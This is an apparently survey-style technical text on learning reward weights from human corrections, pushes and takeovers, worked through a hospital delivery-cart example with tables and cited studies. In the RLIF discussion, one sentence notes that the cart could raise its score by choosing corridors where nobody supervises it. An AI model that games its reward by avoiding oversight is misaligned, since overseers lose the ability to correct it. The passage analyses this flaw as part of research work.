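To see how common such ambiguity is, Larian and colleagues generated 200 small layouts and used every optimal demonstration in each. The demonstrations confined the reward to a thin wedge in some layouts but left a much larger region in others. The larger regions typically occurred in layouts with more cells of one kind, where the features of the best paths differ less from those of other paths. More feedback in the same layout would not have helped, since the calculation already included all of it.

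*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work showing that demonstrations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. A hospital may therefore learn more about the weights from a month of corrections in a second building than from another year of corrections in the first.

### Corrections stop before the weight is known

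The theorem covers features that feedback never touches. But the cart can also go wrong on a tradeoff that people have corrected.

Suppose the software starts with an estimate of 1 for w. The three routes then appear to cost 11, 9 and 13, so the cart takes B. A nurse pushes it to A, which implies w > 3, and the software raises its estimate to 3.5. The costs are now 13.5, 14 and 15.5. The cart correctly takes A, and would correctly take B if A were closed. Nobody has anything left to correct, so the estimate stays at 3.5.

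In a new building, the cart can take route D (6 minutes, 2 near passes) or route E (9.7 minutes, 1 near pass). Avoiding one near pass adds 3.7 minutes to the trip.

| Near-pass weight | Cost of D | Cost of E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (the cart's estimate) | 13.0 | 13.2 | D |
| 4 (the true weight) | 14.0 | 13.7 | E |

The cart makes a mistake, and the theorem doesn't predict it because the tradeoff in both buildings is between delay and near passes. The hospital's three hypothetical questions would have prevented the mistake, since every weight between 3.75 and 5 favours E.

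A higher starting estimate would have hidden a different error. With an estimate of 6, the cart takes A from the first day and receives no correction. It also rightly chooses E in the new building, but elsewhere it would spend five extra minutes to avoid a near pass that is only as bad as four extra minutes.

These errors are fairly cheap. Taking D instead of E costs the people on the ward the equivalent of 0.3 minutes per run, and a correction would raise the bound to 3.7. (With the choice formula at β = 1, though, a person who saw both routes would prefer E only 57% of the time, so real corrections would be unreliable here.)

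Several mathematical results put a limit on the total damage. The closest to the cart's situation is in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), where a system acts for a person in one task after another. The person shows the right behaviour only when the system surprises them by acting worse than they would have. The paper proves an upper limit on the number of surprises, whichever tasks come up, so a learner can limit its errors without ever knowing the exact weights.

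*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) studies a learner that recommends an option in each round and then sees the best one. If the weight vector and the options' feature vectors all have length at most 1, the total expected loss over any number of rounds is at most a constant times √d, where d is the number of features. The computation per round grows exponentially with d, so the method might be practical for the cart's three features, but not for hundreds.

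Near-ties are the difficult cases. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier bound proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance from the true weights to the nearest point at which the best choice changes. In the cart's first building, those points are 3 and 5, each 1 away from the true weight. In the new building, Δ is 0.3, which makes 1/Δ² about 11 times as large. Over many rounds, some tasks may have an even smaller Δ.

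The problem is easier when options come in whole numbers. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite in such problems. The cart example shows why this is plausible. If delays are whole minutes and every route has a limited delay and number of near passes, the best route can change at only finitely many values of the weight. Once none of these values lies between the estimate and the true weight, the cart makes no more mistakes.

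All these guarantees require somebody to show the right choice, as the nurse did on route B. A complaint alone doesn't show it, so the guarantees don't apply to a hospital that receives only complaints.

### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much was collected. They allow each transition between states to have its own reward, rather than requiring rewards to be weighted sums of a few features, which leaves more room for ambiguity.

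Demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best behaviour. If a porter steers the cart along route A every day, w could be any value above 3. Comparisons of whole runs separate more rewards, but they miss bonuses and penalties that cancel out. If the cart gains five points for entering a corridor and loses them when it leaves, the total for a complete run through the corridor stays the same. Comparing fragments of runs can reveal these bonuses and penalties, because some fragments end inside the corridor.

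Human error can make comparisons more informative. If a thousand people choose between A and B and all answer perfectly, they all give the same answer, which shows only that w > 3. If they instead err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and 73% choose A, the cost difference between the options is 1. That difference is w − 3, so w must be 4. Skalse and colleagues explain that perfect answers reveal only the order of the options, while this kind of noise also reveals how far apart they are.

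They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose people are less reliable than the designers think, with β = 0.5 instead of 1. Then only 62% choose A, so the designers infer a difference of 0.5 and estimate w = 3.5, the value that failed in the new building. Unlimited data would make the designers certain of this estimate. With corrections, the designers would also need to know how many people watched the cart take B and did not correct it.

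Knowing the order of the options may not be enough to choose correctly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lift is free half the time, so a trip using it resembles route A on some days and route C on others. Such trips average 11 minutes and 1 near pass. The cart should take B instead of the lift if w = 3.5, and the lift if w = 4.5, yet both weights rank the routes A, B, C. Even error-free comparisons of those three routes therefore can't show which of the two weights is right.

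In a fixed environment, ambiguity is often harmless, because every reward that fits the data leads to the same best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception, as the lift example shows. Ambiguity can do much more harm in a new environment. For demonstrations and many related kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues prove that a learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to the system's actions. If a door in the old building opened half the time, demonstrations there reveal at most the average value of trying it, not how much of that value comes from the door opening and how much from its staying shut. We therefore can't infer from them the value of trying the door in a building where it always opens.

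This result is so strong only because each transition can have its own value. The cart instead has three features with the same weights everywhere, so corrections in one building constrain its behaviour in the next. This makes its weights far easier to recover, but it also makes the cart more vulnerable if the features are wrong.

The same paper shows that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity when each can separate rewards that the other cannot. Most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, which is another reason to collect feedback in more than one building.

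### Acting when several weights are possible

If the weights remain ambiguous, the system still has to act. Most methods pick any reward that fits the data and proceed as if it were correct. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible set of rewards.

In their worked example, a simulated person values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much more the person would like a driver who always steers right than one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback had not settled which driver the person preferred. The midpoint, 0.20, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate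 based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by about 1.64.

Under the same rule, the cart in the new building takes route E when w is known to lie between 3 and 5, because E could turn out to be worse by up to 0.7 and route D by up to 1.3. This is the correct choice. But suppose people have only ever corrected the cart away from near passes, so the only known bound is w > 3. The possible loss from a near pass then has no limit, and the cart would take an hour's detour to avoid one. The designers have to add an upper limit themselves. If they choose 10, the cart will take detours of up to 6.5 minutes, so much of its behaviour depends on a number that nobody on the ward supplied.

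In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers say worst-case methods may be too conservative. They instead plan with the average reward, which minimises the average loss over the feasible set. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 3 and 5, the cart should use 4.

It is difficult to decide what "equally likely" means. Lazzati and Metelli prove that spreading the probability evenly over a range of rewards can favour some behaviours over others, and they construct alternatives that do not. The cart has a similar problem. If the designers spread w evenly between 3 and 10, its average is 6.5. If they instead give a near pass a weight of 1 and spread the weight of a minute evenly between 1/10 and 1/3, the average is equivalent to a near-pass weight of about 4.6. The feedback and the upper limit are the same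 in both cases, but the cart accepts detours nearly two minutes longer in the first.

For error-free demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli's average reward gives 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there, so the system largely replays the demonstrations. This is a sensible fallback for a system with demonstrations, but complaints contain no expert actions to replay.

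### A check to run beforehand

Much of this ambiguity is visible in the route map before the cart makes its first delivery. The designers can look for it in four steps:

1. List the signals that people could realistically give. For each, subtract the features of the run they would reject from those of the run they would prefer.
2. Check whether the differences span all the features, meaning that some combination of them could isolate each feature. In matrix terms, the rank should equal the number of features.
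3. For each weight, look for signals that could push it up and signals that could push it down.
4. Calculate the range that would remain for each weight, and compare it with the choices the cart will face next.

The table shows the list for routes A, B and C.

| Possible signal | Delay | Near passes | Alarms | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from B to A | +3 | −1 | 0 | w > 3 |
| Correction from C to B | −5 | +1 | 0 | w < 5 |
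| Correction from C to A | −2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Stop on B with 2 minutes and 1 near pass left, and a 5-minute wait | +3 | −1 | 0 | w > 3 |

The alarm column contains only zeros, so the rank is 2 instead of 3 and the cart will never learn v. If the alarm sounded at every near pass, the problem would be harder to spot by eye because the column would have nonzero entries, but the rank would still be 2.

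The upper bound on the near-pass weight depends on the correction from C to B. That correction can happen only if the cart takes C when it should have taken B, which requires route A to be closed and the estimate to be above 5. A cart that starts at 1 won't make that mistake. The list should therefore include only signals that the cart's own behaviour could provoke, which for this cart leaves w > 3. Even both bounds together would not settle the choice between D and E in the new building, because the fourth step shows that it changes at 3.7.

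The check depends on the true weights, since they determine which corrections people would make. The designers don't know these weights, so they should repeat the check for several plausible values. The check cannot reveal a feature that nobody listed.

When the check fails, the hospital can create the missing differences. Amin, Jiang and Singh show that a system can identify the reward efficiently if it can choose the tasks in which it observes the person. The cart could deliberately take a noisy route to see whether anybody redirects it, but this would disturb patients. Asking someone to compare a noisy route with a slower, quiet one would provide the same inequality without the noise.

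## Updating the weights from corrections

The nurse's push from route B to route A implies that w, the near-pass weight, is above 3, but the cart needs a specific value to plan its next run. Its software must therefore turn each correction into new weights. Research on robot arms between 2017 and 2021 produced the standard rule for doing this, and most later methods change one part of it.

### The online update

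An ordinary robot arm yields when somebody pushes it and then returns to its planned path, a scheme called impedance control. Its plan never changes, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about the person's weights and use it during the same task. Their robot repeats four steps:

1. Plan the best trajectory under the current weights and follow it, yielding to any push.
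2. When somebody pushes, estimate the trajectory they intended. The software bends the planned path in the direction of the push, keeps both ends fixed and spreads the bend over the neighbouring points.
3. Compare the features of the two trajectories and move the weights in the direction of the difference.
4. Plan again with the new weights.

The third step is the online update:

new weights = old weights + α × [features of the intended trajectory − features of the planned one]

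Here α is the step size. If the weights define a cost instead of a reward, the software subtracts the last term. When the person's push reduces a feature, that feature's weight in the cost increases.

The rule works best when all features have similar sizes, so the cart's designers divide delay by 10 and near passes by 2. Route A then has the features (1, 0.5) and route B has (0.7, 1). In these units, a near pass is worth 5 × (near-pass weight ÷ delay weight) minutes. Suppose the cart starts with cost weights of (1, 0.2), or 1 minute per near pass. It takes B, and the nurse pushes it to A. The feature difference is (0.3, −0.5), and the result depends on how the software uses it:

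| Update | Delay weight | Near-pass weight | Minutes per near pass | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | B |
| All features, step of 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5 | A |
| All features, step of 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 2.6 | B |
| Only the feature that changed most, step of 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | A |

The true value is 4. With the smaller step, the cart repeats its mistake and the nurse has to push it again, which brings the estimate to 5. The rule moves the weights in the right direction but doesn't check whether they now favour the route the nurse chose.

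The choice of units matters as much as the step size. If the designers had divided near passes by 5 and again started at 1 minute per near pass, the full step would have given only 2 minutes, and the cart would have stayed on B. The inequality w > 3 does not depend on the units.

The update rule can also undo an earlier correction. At 5 minutes per near pass, routes B and C tie. Suppose a closed corridor rules out A, the cart takes C, and somebody pushes it onto B. A full step changes the weights from (0.7, 0.7) to (1.2, 0.2), or 0.8 minutes per near pass, which is below the starting estimate. When A reopens, the cart takes B again. The two corrections together imply that w is between 3 and 5, but the software uses each one once and then discards it.

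Comparison-based RLHF avoids this by storing the answers and fitting the reward to all of them. For a weighted sum, each step of the fit also follows the feature difference, but the Bradley-Terry model multiplies it by the probability of the wrong answer under the current weights. For someone who prefers A to B, that probability is 0.55 at the cart's starting weights, so a step size of 1 gives 2.8 minutes per near pass. The steps shrink as the weights fit the answer better. Updates from corrections don't shrink in this way, although the corrections stop once the cart behaves well.

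### Where the rule comes from

Losey and colleagues derive the update from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's weights, and each push is an observation of them. The robot would ideally keep a probability for every possible set of weights and choose actions that are best on average, taking into account what it might learn later. That calculation is too slow for an arm that has to react while somebody is holding it, so the paper makes three simplifications:

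- The robot plans as if it will know the true weights at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, but it also means that the robot never acts just to gain information. Research on shared autonomy had used the same shortcut to infer where a user is steering (see "Learning from a user's steering in shared autonomy").
- It keeps only the most probable set of weights instead of a probability for each.
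- It compares whole trajectories, because working out the long-term value of every possible push would take too long.

The observation model is the choice formula with an added penalty for distance from the planned path, since pushing takes effort. The paper approximates the sum over all the trajectories the person might have intended, then combines this with a normal distribution centered on the starting weights. The update gives exactly the most probable weights under this model, with α as the variance of the normal distribution. Choosing a step of 1 instead of 0.5 for the cart means trusting the starting weights less.

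Losey and colleagues measured how much the shortcuts increased regret by simulating a task small enough to solve more fully. The online update had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller solution. This is encouraging, but the fuller solution also used the first shortcut and considered only two possible values for a single weight.

### What coactive learning guarantees

The same rule had already appeared in coactive learning, where a system proposes something and the user returns an improvement that need not be the best possible. The Preference Perceptron, the basic algorithm in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), starts with every weight at zero and adds the feature difference after each round.

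*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the algorithm to robot arms and proves this bound on the average regret over T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2C‖w*‖ / (q√T) + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (qT)

Regret here is relative to the best trajectory. C limits the size of the features, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weight vector. q is the share of the possible improvement that each correction is supposed to achieve, and ξ is the shortfall in a round where it achieves less. For example, the 13-minute detour without near passes has a weighted total of 13, compared with 14 for A and 15 for B. Lower is better, so a push from B to A achieves half the possible improvement and q is 0.5.

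If people always achieve the share q, the second term is zero, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. This guarantee is useful because the nurse only has to know a better route, whereas the guarantees in the previous section required somebody to show the best one.

But the bound depends on people continuing to make corrections. When staff leave a bad run uncorrected, the shortfall is q times the whole improvement they could have made. If they do this every day, the second term never shrinks and the bound is useless.

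The weights can also be wrong even when the regret is low. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* shows this with a simulated pendulum. At two of the three correction sizes tested, the online update settled on wrong weights, even though the pendulum's motion came to match the desired motion and the regret fell to zero. Such an error does no harm until the system faces a new choice, like the one between routes D and E in the cart's new building.

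### Two studies on a robot arm

Losey and colleagues tested the update with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-joint robot arm carried a cup in three tasks. In each task one weight was wrong, so the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired path beforehand and had to correct the arm with as little interaction as possible. They did each task twice with the learning arm and twice with an arm under ordinary impedance control.

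People used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned, and its path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The participants' ratings, on a seven-point scale where higher is better, point the same way except on predictability:

| Rating | Ordinary arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| It understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
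| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The ordinary arm could not learn, so it was a weak baseline. The study shows that people can change a robot's behaviour by pushing it, but it does not show that pushes work better than comparisons.

When there is more than one feature, a push meant to correct one can change another. Someone who presses the arm towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the update then changes the weight on tilting. The paper proposes updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation where a person kept accidentally pulling the cup towards their body, this reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

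Twelve other people then tried both versions on the real arm. When the weights on cup angle and table distance were both wrong, one-feature updates led to more accurate final weights than all-feature updates did. When only the table weight was wrong, one-feature updates protected the cup angle, which was already correct, but left the table distance further from the target.

In both tasks, one-feature updates moved weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants also felt they had less to undo, though they did not feel more successful. The force they used and the time they spent pushing did not differ significantly.

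For the cart, the one-feature rule gives 3.5 and the all-feature rule gives 5, and it isn't obvious which better reflects the nurse's push. Tilting a cup is an accident, but route A takes three extra minutes in order to avoid a near pass. The all-feature rule treats the delay as something the nurse wanted, which seems wrong. The one-feature rule ignores the delay, so the push would count just as much if the delay were one minute. Neither rule uses the most informative part of the correction, which is that the nurse accepted three extra minutes to avoid one near pass.

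The one-feature rule also depends on the units of each feature. If the designers divide near passes by 5, delay becomes the feature that changed most. The rule then lowers the delay weight to 0.7, and the estimate rises from 1 minute per near pass to only 1.4.

### Using only the direction of a push

The online update treats the size of a push as an accurate measure of the change the person wants. This causes problems when the robot is nearly right, because the closer it is to the desired motion, the easier it is to overshoot. Suppose the cart passes people at 1 metre, and a nurse who would like 1.2 metres pushes it out to 2. The push is in the right direction, but the corrected path may be worse than the original.

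*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* therefore ignores the size. It replaces the online update with a cutting-plane method, which works on the feasible region:

1. Start with a region wide enough to contain the true weights.
2. Fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region and use its centre as the current weights.
3. Plan a trajectory with these weights and let the person push the robot while it moves.
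4. Use the push to draw a plane through the current weights, with the true weights on one side. Discard the other side.
5. Repeat until the region is small enough.

The person chooses the angle of each cut, and the software sets its position. A plane through the centre of the region removes a good share of it at any angle.

With one unknown weight, this amounts to halving the range of possible values. Suppose the range starts at 0 to 10 and the cart can shift its path by any small amount, so that every error in w shows in its behaviour. The cart tries 5 and is too cautious, so somebody pushes it towards a quicker path. It then tries 2.5 and 3.75, and both times somebody pushes it further from people. The range is now 3.75 to 5, the same as after the three well-chosen comparisons in the previous section. But the real cart has only three routes. At 5 it takes route A and nobody pushes it, so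 the range stays at 0 to 10.

With four weights, every correction removes at least a quarter of the region's volume. If each weight starts between 0 and 5, at most 55 corrections shrink the region to the volume of a box with sides of 0.2. The weights can still be inaccurate, because a region with a small volume can be long and thin, as it is for the cart when no route sets off an alarm, so the check of the route map is still needed.

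A mistaken correction can also do more lasting damage with this method than with the online update. The software keeps every cut, so the nurse's first correction continues to limit the possible weights, but a single push in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the true weights. The paper's remedy is to average several pushes before making a cut.

Seventeen volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college compared the method with the online update in two computer games. They used a keyboard to steer a robot arm around an obstacle and a drone through a gate, with five rounds per method in each game. The software had no information about the obstacle or the gate.

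| Measure | Direction only | Online update |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, arm | 98% | 80% |
| Successful rounds, drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round, drone | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The interface probably contributed to these large differences. For the online update, the size of a correction depended on how long the player held down a key, which is harder to judge than a push on a real arm. A round also counted as a success when the robot completed the task, whatever its final weights were, so three or four corrections were enough even though the guarantee for the weights allows for dozens.

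Another person, who was new to the method, used three corrections to teach a real drone to fly through a gate. On the third flight, the person saw a collision coming and pressed a key before the drone stopped itself just short of the gate. The software could still use that correction. People often act before a failure, and their timing is itself evidence (see "Using the timing of interventions and the absence of one").

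### Corrections that belong together

All these methods assume that each push makes sense by itself. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this assumption fails. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet area squeezes the bag, so the person then moves the second arm to restore the bag's shape. A learner that updates from the first push alone learns that squeezing the bag is acceptable.

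Their method scores the whole sequence of pushes so far. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the rewards of the trajectories after every push, giving recent ones more influence, and subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this score with the highest score any sequence of the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. The candidate whose score comes closest to its maximum is the most probable. Finding these best sequences is slow, so the software computes them before the task starts.

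Nine people corrected the real arms, five times each, and the software had to pick the right weights from three candidates:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% |
| Only the final trajectory | 53% |
| Each push independently | 31% |

Treating pushes as independent was no better here than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. The final trajectory missed information because nobody could correct both arms at once. In an online experiment with 15 other people, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence of corrections with one robot, but much worse with two.

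The final path might therefore be enough for a hospital with one cart. But if a porter has to pull the cart past one patient to get it away from three others, the software should wait for the second movement before lowering the near-pass weight. The method's main limitation is that it chooses among a few prepared sets of weights, while the cart's near-pass weight could be any number.

### When no known feature explains the correction

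Suppose the cart is blocking a lift, and a nurse pushes it out of the way and onto route A. The cart's cost function has no term for blocking a lift. The push adds three minutes and removes a near pass, so the online update raises the near-pass weight as if the nurse had objected to near passes. Every later run will be slower than it should be, and the cart will still block the lift.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the robot a way to notice this. They ask how efficient the push was. If somebody wants the arm closer to the table, they will push it roughly straight down. If they push hard sideways and the arm happens to sink a little, a much smaller push could have produced the same change in height, so height was probably not what they cared about. The measure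 is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of components in a push, and λ is the penalty on effort. The expression estimates β, the rationality parameter in the choice formula. A push much larger than u* gives a low estimate, which suggests that the robot's features do not include what the person wanted to change.

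To learn what counts as a low value, Bobu and colleagues recorded corrections from 12 people whose instructions they knew. Values were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. When the robot lacked that feature, the pushes still noticeably changed its other features, so an ordinary update would have taught it something false.

The software then converts β̂ into the probability that a known feature explains the push, and makes the update smaller when this probability is low. Suppose the probability for the nurse's shove at the lift reduces the update to a fifth of a full step. The cart's weights then move from (1, 0.2) to (0.94, 0.3), which makes one near pass equivalent to 1.6 minutes. A full step would have made it equivalent to 5 minutes.

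Twelve new participants corrected a robot arm on four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from the robot's model. The cautious update had significantly lower regret than the ordinary one on those two tasks, and there was no significant difference on the other two. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious update, but did not feel that the robot understood them better or completed the task better. This is expected, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction and does not teach it what the person meant.

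It can also fail without warning when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. In a related test, people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for that. After one such path, the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Paths that ignored the laptop lowered this confidence, so varied examples help.

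The designers still have to decide what the robot does when its confidence is low. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask, while one that gets occasional corrections could ignore the push. In a hospital, ignoring it seems to waste useful information. If the cart stored every unexplained push with its time and place, the designers could work out from a cluster at the lift doors which feature to add.

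### What recent work has changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps much of this framework but supplements pushes with other evidence. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken explanations, on the grounds that a push shows precisely what to change and a remark explains why. It uses Losey and colleagues' observation model for pushes, including the penalty on effort.

*QuickLAP* also replaces the single step size with a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the robot is about each weight and how the uncertainties are related, so weights the robot is sure of barely change. If the cart's designers fix the delay weight and give the near-pass weight a variance of 1, the nurse's push changes the weights to (1, 0.7), or 3.5 minutes per near pass. This matches the one-feature result, but prior knowledge now determines which weight changes, instead of units. A remark such as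 "you're blocking the lift" could prevent the false lesson. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) likewise uses targeted explanations to repair a wrong reward.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses people's pushes to find the directions in which a robot's movements need adjusting, rather than to learn weights. The robot then practises within those directions and keeps what scores well on the task's reward. It never treats the corrections as targets to copy, so a clumsy push does less damage. But the method needs a reward to begin with. It could help the cart steer more smoothly around a bed, but someone would still have to specify how many minutes a near pass is worth.

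*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, from October 2026, addresses the side effects of corrections by having the person change the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these. In an environment edit, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The motion's features stay constant, so only the moved objects can explain the edit.

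The paper uses these edits to learn new features, and its main test places a cup beside a laptop that the robot should avoid. None of the models learned from corrections of the robot that the laptop mattered and the cup did not. When the edits moved the laptop away, a model with hand-designed inputs, such as the arm's distance to each object, learned roughly the right feature. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area as bad, but they did better than the hand-designed model in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

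The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unknown whether other people would find this way of correcting a robot natural. Ward staff can't move a patient's bed to teach a cart, but they could move a virtual bed in a simulation. The paper collects its edits in extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass too close to things without harm.

The paper's most promising idea for tradeoff weights, still untested, is that edits at the boundary of what a person will accept could show how strong a preference is. Suppose a member of staff adjusts two simulated runs until each is only just acceptable. One takes 12 minutes with one near pass, and the other takes 8 minutes with two. If a near pass counts as w extra minutes, both totals equal that person's tolerance, so 12 + w = 8 + 2w, and w = 4. The designers would not need to know the tolerance, and not knowing it is the main obstacle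 to learning from bare complaints. They would, however, have to assume that it stayed the same for both runs.

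## Using the timing of interventions and the absence of one

The methods in the previous section learn from what a correction changed, but they don't use its timing or the runs in which nobody intervened. A supervisor who can take over at any moment is also choosing at every moment whether to do so, and usually leaves the system alone. Several research groups have tried to learn from those choices.

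Suppose that a porter walks behind the cart with a remote control during its trial period. The porter's silence can put an upper limit on the near-pass weight, w, which complaints cannot do. If the porter knows route A and lets the cart complete it, the route's cost was within the porter's tolerance, T, so 10 + w ≤ T. If T is 15 minutes, w is at most 5.

Silence also helps when T is unknown, because one silence and one takeover together show which of two runs has the lower cost, even if the porter never saw them side by side. Suppose the same porter accepts route A but takes over on route B because the cost of the whole run would exceed T. Then 10 + w ≤ T < 7 + 2w, so w > 3 whatever the value of T. If a porter accepts B but takes over on C, then 7 + 2w ≤ T < 12 + w, so w < 5.

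These inequalities hold only if silence means acceptance and the porter's tolerance is the same on both runs. Neither is safe to assume.

### Four assumptions about takeovers

The simplest assumption is that whatever a supervisor leaves alone is good enough. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues based their 2020 method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), on this assumption. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) explains that EIL counts the moments just before a takeover as bad and the moments without a takeover as good, and learns a cost function that separates the two. It then trains the robot to keep this cost low and to imitate what the person did while in control.

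The designers have to decide how long a window counts as "just before" an intervention. If the porter takes over in the fifth minute of route B and the window is ten seconds, the cart learns that its approach to a patient was bad. With a three-minute window, it also learns to avoid a stretch of empty corridor.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, object to this tuning and to EIL's practice of imitating the robot's unreliable actions wherever nobody intervened. Their method gives the person's actions a value of 1 and the interrupted actions a value of −1. Uncorrected actions get no label, and their values depend on what they lead to. Two mobile robots, one a wheeled delivery robot, learned from scratch within 15 minutes. The tasks were moving forward without collisions and following a person. This is encouraging for the cart,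 but the method produces a rule for acting, and nobody can read off from it how many minutes a near pass is worth.

A second assumption is that a takeover is a penalty. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) points out that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the danger but hasn't shown the car how to drive. RLIF therefore gives the step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for behaviour that leads to few takeovers, without having to assume that the person's steering is good.

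In simulation, this let robots do much better than their supervisors. On the Hopper task, RLIF reached 108% of a reference expert's score with a supervisor that scored about 15%. HG-DAgger, a standard method that imitates the supervisor's corrections, reached 25%.

But the simulated supervisor was much better at judging actions than at controlling the robot. It usually took over when a separate, more accurate value function rated its own action better than the robot's by some margin. When takeovers came at random instead, RLIF's average score on a pen-turning task fell from 78 to 35. A human operator also spent about 20 minutes using RLIF to teach a real robot arm to insert a peg, so some real takeovers are informative enough to learn from.

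RLIF's reward counts takeovers rather than harm, which is a problem for learning tradeoff weights. A takeover to save one minute and one to prevent a collision both score −1. The cart could also improve its score by preferring corridors where nobody is supervising it.

### Gain against effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people take over when the expected gain is worth the effort. They use a probit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no decisions:

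P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The value of an action is the total reward that should follow from it. Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. The term c is the effort of taking over, in the same units as the reward. The robot's value is an expectation because the person has to decide whether to take over before the robot acts, based on a mental model of what it will do.

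Suppose the porter sees the cart set off on route B and could switch it to A. Switching gains (7 + 2w) − (10 + w), or w − 3. The table shows how often the porter takes over when doing so takes no effort and when the effort is as bad as two minutes of delay.

| Near-pass weight | Gain from switching | Takeovers if c = 0 | Takeovers if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
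| 4 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 99.9% | 84% |

When w has its true value of 4, a porter for whom c is 2 lets the mistake pass 84% of the time. Designers who assumed c = 0 would wrongly take that silence as evidence that w is 2 rather than 4, because silence is about five times as likely under the lower weight in their model. With the right value of c, silence is likely under both weights, so the designers learn very little from it.

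The takeover rate on route B depends only on w − c, so it can't distinguish a porter who hardly minds near passes from one who minds them a lot but dislikes using the remote control. To separate the two, the hospital needs a choice that doesn't involve near passes. If the cart takes route C while A is free, taking over saves two minutes whatever w is. A porter who takes over half the time in that case has an effort term of 2.

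Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task rather than measuring it in this way. In simulation, they chose it so that takeovers covered less than 30% of the steps. Their simulated supervisors also followed MILE's formula, which gave MILE an advantage over the methods it beat.

The better evidence comes from ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it fitted a block through a hole. MILE predicted their takeovers more accurately than an ordinary neural network or a constant guess of "no takeover". Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the formula accounts only for the present moment and assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot is about to do.

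### Judging what the robot was about to do

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) removes much of that guesswork by displaying the robot's predicted path for the next second. The person takes over if the path looks bad. The software then records that the person's action was better than the robot's in each of the next L predicted states, and it trains on these pairs of actions with a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model.

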